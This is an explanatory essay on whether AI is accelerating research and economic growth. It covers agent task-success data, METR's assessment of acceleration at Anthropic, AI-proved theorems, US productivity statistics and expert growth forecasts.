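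In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day. Running time is a poor measure of research, because people can set agents to work on things they would never have bothered to do themselves. Success on the tasks that researchers hand over is more informative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates:

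| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September data, but by November researchers were crediting the company's coding agent with helping to produce key insights behind its GPT-6.2 Astra model.

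Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index that measures AI's share of research directly, weighting each task by how much human working time it takes. AI leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

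Claude itself supplied some of the ratings, so there is good reason to distrust their exact level. A change in the model doing the rating could have contributed to the steep rise, though a constant bias could not have produced it.

If Claude's 26 percent took none of the researchers' time, they could do the other 74 percent about 1.35 times as fast. Total research would increase by the same factor if every task were indispensable. If tasks can partly replace one another, with ε at 0.5, the formula for free tasks gives a factor of about 1.8. The true gain is probably smaller than either figure, because people spend time supervising Claude and experiments need computing power as well as labour.

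The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing much faster than the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a November estimate that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If AI supplied 1 percent as much research as people do and its contribution grew 4.6-fold a year, it would supply almost as much as people after three years. But capacity only limits how much AI can be used, and customers use most kinds of AI for work other than research.

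### Whether AI research has sped up

AI doing more tasks would mean little if AI systems were improving no faster than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

METR used an index that combines many test results into one score for each model. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The ratio for models from all developers was 1.4.

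METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast. When OpenAI put a hypothetical trade to 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, agents multiply each person's output by a similar amount, about 1.7. Both figures are imprecise, but a speed-up of this size is large for a single year and far short of the tenfold one in the most dramatic scenarios.

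Another possible cause of faster progress is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to these models, whose scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers could have achieved this speed-up without help from AI. But reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's baseline period, so they explain less of a further acceleration after October 2025.

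Outsiders cannot properly check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

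Even if the figure of 1.6 is accurate, it doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A single jump in research effort also speeds up progress for a time, and economists would need several years of data to distinguish that from continuing acceleration. The figure also covers only one small field, while much of technology growth depends on research on crops, medicines and materials.

### Theorems proved with AI

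AI's most striking results have been in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Later that month, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Another AI proof showed that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

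These results weaken one argument for stagnation, that AI can speed up routine work but cannot contribute original ideas. They are much less useful for estimating a rate of progress. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9 percent. Mathematicians had accumulated these problems over decades, and one model could attempt them all at once. If the same model tried again, it would probably solve far fewer, because it has already failed on the remaining problems. Keeping up the pace would require better models, as a β above zero implies.

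Computers can also check mathematical proofs, an advantage that most research lacks. People still lose time to errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others on the same day. A new drug or battery needs physical tests, which take longer and which an AI system cannot complete by reasoning alone.

Research productivity measures percentage gains, not the number of proofs, papers or patents. Suppose a field has 100,000 papers and adds 5,000 a year, all equally useful, so its knowledge grows by 5 percent a year. If AI doubles the yearly number to 10,000, growth rises to 10 percent. But if the number then stays at 10,000, growth is back at 5 percent after ten years, when the field has 200,000 papers. If the extra papers are only a tenth as useful as the others, growth initially rises to just 5.5 percent.

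A proof may also have no effect on what the economy can produce, or only a distant one. The autumn's theorems could eventually matter for technology, but nobody can yet estimate how much, if at all, they will raise TFP.

### Time saved and papers submitted

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covers more fields. It reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, 40 hours of work would take about 33. If scientists spent all the saved time on more research of the same quality, their effective research effort would rise by about 21 percent.

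In the idea production function with β at 3 and λ at 1, a one-off gain of that size, a 21 percent rise in all research effort, would lift technology growth from 1.4 to 1.7 percent at first. Growth would then drift back towards its old rate, leaving technology about 7 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. US research effort normally grows that much in four or five years, so the time savings reported in 2026 would postpone a slowdown but not prevent it.

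The gain is probably smaller in practice. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Producing hypotheses had apparently sped up more than testing them, as would be expected if testing were the weak link. Scientists could still make more discoveries despite a growing backlog if they tested as many hypotheses as before and chose them better. The survey measured respondents' impressions of time saved, so it cannot show whether they discovered more.

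A study that seemed to measure discoveries more directly turned out to be unreliable. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the number of new materials a company's laboratory discovered. MIT reviewed the work and announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Economists who had taken the study as early proof that AI raises research productivity can no longer rely on it.

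Scientists are writing more papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Its operators reported that figure in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). They also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and announced a limit of two papers a month per submitter. Submissions rose further in October despite the limit.

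The growth in papers probably overstates the growth in ideas, because AI has made writing papers easier more than it has made finding results easier. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that AI tools help individual scientists but narrow the range of topics that science covers. If scientists crowd into the topics where AI works best, they are more likely to duplicate one another's work. That would lower λ, so total research effort would produce less progress than the gains to each scientist suggest.

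### Output per hour since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US business outside farming had risen by 2.1 percent in a year, the figure in the title of Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4 percent. The release also puts the figure in a longer context:

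| Growth in output per hour, per year | Business outside farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average (since 1947; manufacturing since 1987) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | −0.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered to about its average since 1947. Output per hour in late 2026 was therefore about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the 2007–2019 pace. The average includes the slow decades after 1973, so returning to it is hardly a sign of explosive growth. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not recover.

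In recent decades TFP, which excludes gains from extra equipment and schooling, has grown about 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than output per hour. If that gap has stayed the same, TFP has grown roughly 1.4 or 1.5 percent a year since 2019. The true figure may well be lower, because companies have spent heavily on data centres and each worker now has more capital.

Even TFP can rise without any change in technology. A restaurant with the same staff and kitchen serves more meals on a busy night than on a quiet one, and this would show up in the statistics as higher productivity. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, publishes a TFP series that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. He estimates this mainly from changes in hours per worker, assuming that firms that need more from their staff ask for both longer hours and more effort.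 The adjustment matters most over short periods, because firms cannot keep raising effort for decades.

In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours did not change, so output per hour rose at the same rate. Better technology could explain this, but so could workers being busier during the same hours. A single quarter is weak evidence for either explanation.

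### How much of the recovery is due to AI

Productivity growth has recovered from 1.5 to 2.3 percent a year, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. Aghion and Bunel forecast that AI will add about 0.7 points a year over a decade, which would account for nearly all of an increase that size. Acemoglu's forecast for a decade is less than 0.1 points a year, which would account for very little of it. Because these are forecasts, they don't measure what AI has contributed so far.

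The timing suggests that AI has contributed little to the faster productivity growth so far. ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, appeared in November 2022, three years after growth picked up, and agents that can complete hours of work on their own are much newer. If AI were the main cause, growth should have risen as more people used it, yet the past year's 2.4 percent is almost the same as the average since 2019. AI's role could still be larger than this comparison suggests, because the average includes unusual gains during the pandemic, when low-productivity services closed and the remaining workers produced more per hour. AI may have kept growth up as those gains faded.

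AI can also raise output before anyone uses it productively. A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if its computers never make another firm more efficient. GDP figures therefore mix the effects of building AI infrastructure with those of using AI. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would separate the two better, though early adopters may also be better managed.

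Revisions are another reason for caution, since they raised the yearly figure by 0.3 points between November and December. In the scenario where research effort grows by only 1 percent a year, technology growth falls by about 0.2 points in the first five years. Both that fall and the effect of AI that Acemoglu predicts would be smaller than one month's revision. US productivity data since 2019 are evidence against an explosion already under way, but they aren't yet enough to distinguish a slow decline from a gradual acceleration.

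### The case for delayed effects

People who expect more from AI point out that earlier technologies, such as the electric motor, took decades to have their full effect on productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom from computers began around 1995.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its operations around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10 percent, although those ten workers are building something valuable. If the new methods later raise output to 120, statisticians attribute the whole rise to productivity because they never recorded the earlier work as investment. Measured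 productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards.

This account plausibly explains why AI's effect would be small in 2026, but growth would also be slow if AI never had much effect. Economists can test the account by looking for the hidden investment. If the account is right, firms that reorganise around AI should spend heavily on training and new procedures, then pull ahead of similar firms several years later. If the heaviest users have no such lead by the early 2030s, delay will be a much less convincing explanation. AI should need less time than electricity did, because people can use it on computers they already own, without rebuilding a factory.

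Discoveries made with AI take longer to raise productivity than AI's direct use in offices. Alston and Pardey stressed that agricultural research raises productivity over many later years, and a medicine needs years of trials before patients can buy it. Productivity figures for 2026 therefore mostly reflect research done long before AI could help much. Research done by AI in 2026 might not noticeably affect output until the 2030s or later, even if it eventually matters a great deal. AI's success rate on research tasks and the speed at which laboratories test its ideas should therefore show an acceleration sooner than national productivity will.

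## Forecasts and expert judgements

Most economists who project growth decades ahead expect it to slow down or stay near its historical rate. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) reviews existing projections and finds general agreement that income per person worldwide will grow more slowly in the coming decades. Many projections cannot show whether the pattern of growth will change. Davidson examined models that run to 2100 and found that most assume technology will advance at a constant rate, so they provide no independent evidence that it will. Experts can at least consider events that such models leave out.

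### The survey of growth experts

Davidson relied on a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, who asked experts how fast world income per person would grow on average up to 2100. The combined answers fit a bell curve with a mean of 2.06 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. The curve implies a 31 percent chance of growth below 1.5 percent and a less than 1 percent chance of growth above 5 percent. Davidson treats 1.5 percent growth for the world as roughly equivalent to 1 percent at the frontier, so the experts saw something close to stagnation as a serious possibility.

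The tiny chance of very fast growth comes mostly from the shape of the probability curve, because Christensen and colleagues did not ask about outcomes that experts considered less than 10 percent likely. They showed the experts growth data for 1900–2000, but nothing about the acceleration over earlier centuries or what advanced AI might do. The experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, even after receiving a warning and practice questions, as these experts did.

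A century-long average can also hide a late burst of growth. If growth stayed at 2 percent until the 2090s and then ran at 30 percent for ten years, the average would still be only about 5 percent.

Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, described a similar survey at a Stanford seminar in October 2025. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, leading growth economists again expected growth of about 2 percent a year, and most were 90 percent confident that it would be between 1 and 4 percent. Besiroglu thinks economists rely heavily on the steady post-war record and tend to study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper rather than when machines gain new abilities. Relying on the post-war record is reasonable for forecasting the next few years, but neither habit prepares economists well to judge whether AI will replace researchers.

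### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson is about 75 percent confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income. He reached this view partly by elimination. In most other theories, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has one exact value, and a slight change sends growth towards zero or infinity. The population explanation avoids this problem for the past because the population did grow roughly exponentially. It also implies that income growth will slow unless AI takes over people's work.

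His forecast therefore depends on whether anyone develops what he calls a virtual worker by 2080, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He put the chance at about 45 percent, based mainly on a colleague's estimate of when enough computing power would become affordable. The table's last column gives his overall probabilities, which add up to slightly more than 100 percent because he rounded them. The other two columns follow from the steps he used to reach those probabilities.

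| Growth of world income per person this century | With a virtual worker by 2080 | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 60% | 2% | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 16% | 0% | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5–5% | 14% | 34% | about 25% |
| Average below 1.5% | 10% | 64% | about 40% |

The 60 percent is the product of an 80 percent chance that such AI would tend to make growth explosive and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. The second figure is the weaker one, because Davidson says he had done very little research on bottlenecks. He warns that on another day he might have put the overall chance of explosive growth anywhere from 15 to 60 percent. He is confident only that explosive growth, steady growth and stagnation should each be given a probability above 10 percent.

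Davidson published these figures in 2021, before ChatGPT. Someone who now put the chance of a virtual worker at 80 percent and kept his other numbers would get a 48 percent chance of explosive growth and a 21 percent chance of stagnation. Progress in AI since 2021 is a reason to think stagnation less likely, even for someone who accepts everything he wrote about economics.

### MacAskill on stagnation

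The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that technological stagnation is a serious possibility. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* identifies his two main premises: innovation keeps getting harder, and fertility falls as countries get richer. Together these form the semi-endogenous argument for stagnation. The post interprets him as saying that stagnation is inevitable, but the premises imply this only if nothing replaces human researchers.

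MacAskill is concerned mainly with survival rather than lost income. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes his comparison of civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop but may reach safety at the top if they keep going. Similarly, a society could get stuck with technology that is dangerous enough to destroy it but not advanced enough to protect it.

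The length of the stagnation matters because small risks add up. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 10 percent if new technology removes the danger after a century, but 63 percent if progress stalls for a thousand years. This argument assumes that new inventions remove dangers faster than they create them.

In the book, MacAskill put the chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, at no lower than 10 percent over the next fifty years. By 2025 he was writing mainly about the problems of rapid progress rather than stagnation. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", he and Fin Moorhouse expected AI to fit a century of progress into a decade. This forecast is compatible with his earlier argument about stagnation, which assumed that humans would do the research rather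 than AI.

### What each forecast assumes about AI

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to growth, ranging from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about 30. They include Acemoglu's estimate, Epoch AI's GATE model, and work by the OECD, Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), and the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

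| Forecast | Effect on growth per year | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Less than 0.1 points | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cuts their labour costs by 27% |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 points | AI affects about 10% of GDP at first |
| OECD (2025), for countries such as the US | 0.4–1.3 points | AI makes existing tasks cheaper, depending on a country's industries and rate of adoption |
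| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | AI can replace up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Growth reaches about 18% | Machines can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | Growth reaches 30% by 2035 | The number of tasks AI can do depends on computing power and algorithms |

Several of these figures are answers to different questions. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow if machines could do every task, without forecasting that they will, and in another of their scenarios growth continues as usual. The lower forecasts mostly add up savings on work that people already do. Penn Wharton's, for example, leaves out new products.

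Acemoglu's forecast suggests that Cunningham was only partly right to conclude that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If AI took over every task instead of 4.6 percent of them, with the same 27 percent saving, Acemoglu's method would give a total gain of about 15 percent over the decade, or roughly 1.4 percentage points a year. That is 20 times his forecast but still far below explosive growth. Part of the remaining gap reflects assumptions about AI, because machines that worked without people would save far more than 27 percent. The rest comes from economics, since his method has no feedback from higher output to more machines and research.

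A model's output does not always match what its creators believe. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years and thinks such growth will take longer to arrive.

Some people in the AI industry have made similarly dramatic predictions. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30 percent or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, although two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent a year. Anthropic's own economic model produces double-digit growth only in the most extreme of its scenarios.

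### Growth if AI advances quickly

To separate the two questions, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast US growth overall and under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. It can do years' worth of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it.

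The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The table gives the median forecasts for annual GDP growth.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
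| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, but doubt about rapid AI progress explains little of their caution about growth. When told to assume such progress, they raised their growth forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits soon, but have a higher baseline of 4 to 5 percent.

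The economists' most common reason was that firms take decades to adopt a new technology fully, as they did with electricity and computers. They also pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce growth if many people stopped working or unrest broke out. They were much less certain about this scenario than about the future in general, and their typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent.

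The median economist does not expect stagnation either, and forecasts GDP growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s. Two published forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are well below that, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The US population should be growing very slowly by then, so 2.5 percent would mean income per person growing slightly faster than its historical 2 percent. The economists also expect TFP growth to rise from about 1 percent to 1.5 percent by 2050. In the growth model with β at 3, TFP growth would fall to about 0.8 percent over 25 years if research effort grew by only 1 percent a year.

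AI accounts for only part of this optimism. Under the slow scenario, economists still expect output per hour to grow by 2 percent a year in the late 2040s. They may think that AI will catch up after 2030, or that research will keep expanding faster than the population. They may also have extended the past trend, which the survey displayed prominently.

The results have other weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but their final sample had 121, only two of them from the group of well-known economists. The forecasts also predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026. A separate panel in February 2026 already considered rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

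### Disagreement about AI and about growth

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for GDP growth in the late 2040s. About 80 percent reflects each economist's own uncertainty, 19 percent reflects differences over how much growth a given scenario would bring, and only 0.3 percent reflects differences over how likely the scenarios are. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI and not about how fast it will improve.

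Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, but this has little effect on their growth forecasts, largely because they think AI matters little for growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that gap changes the overall forecast by only 0.1 points. Under Davidson's view of the economics, the same disagreement would change the forecast far more.

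The survey also counts some disagreements about AI as disagreements about economics. Its scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who choose the same one may still disagree about whether machines will do all research by 2045. The rapid scenario covers "most" tasks, while explosive growth may require AI to do nearly all of them. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth in that scenario and a researcher who expects 30 percent after full automation could agree about how growth works and disagree about whether AI will do the last few tasks.

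Even if forecasters agreed about those tasks, they could still disagree about growth. Davidson gave a 40 percent chance that growth would not become explosive even with a virtual worker, and most of the economists' reasons for caution, such as slow adoption and scarce energy, would still apply for a time. A survey about growth ten years after AI becomes able to do every job, including physical work, would test this economic disagreement much more directly.
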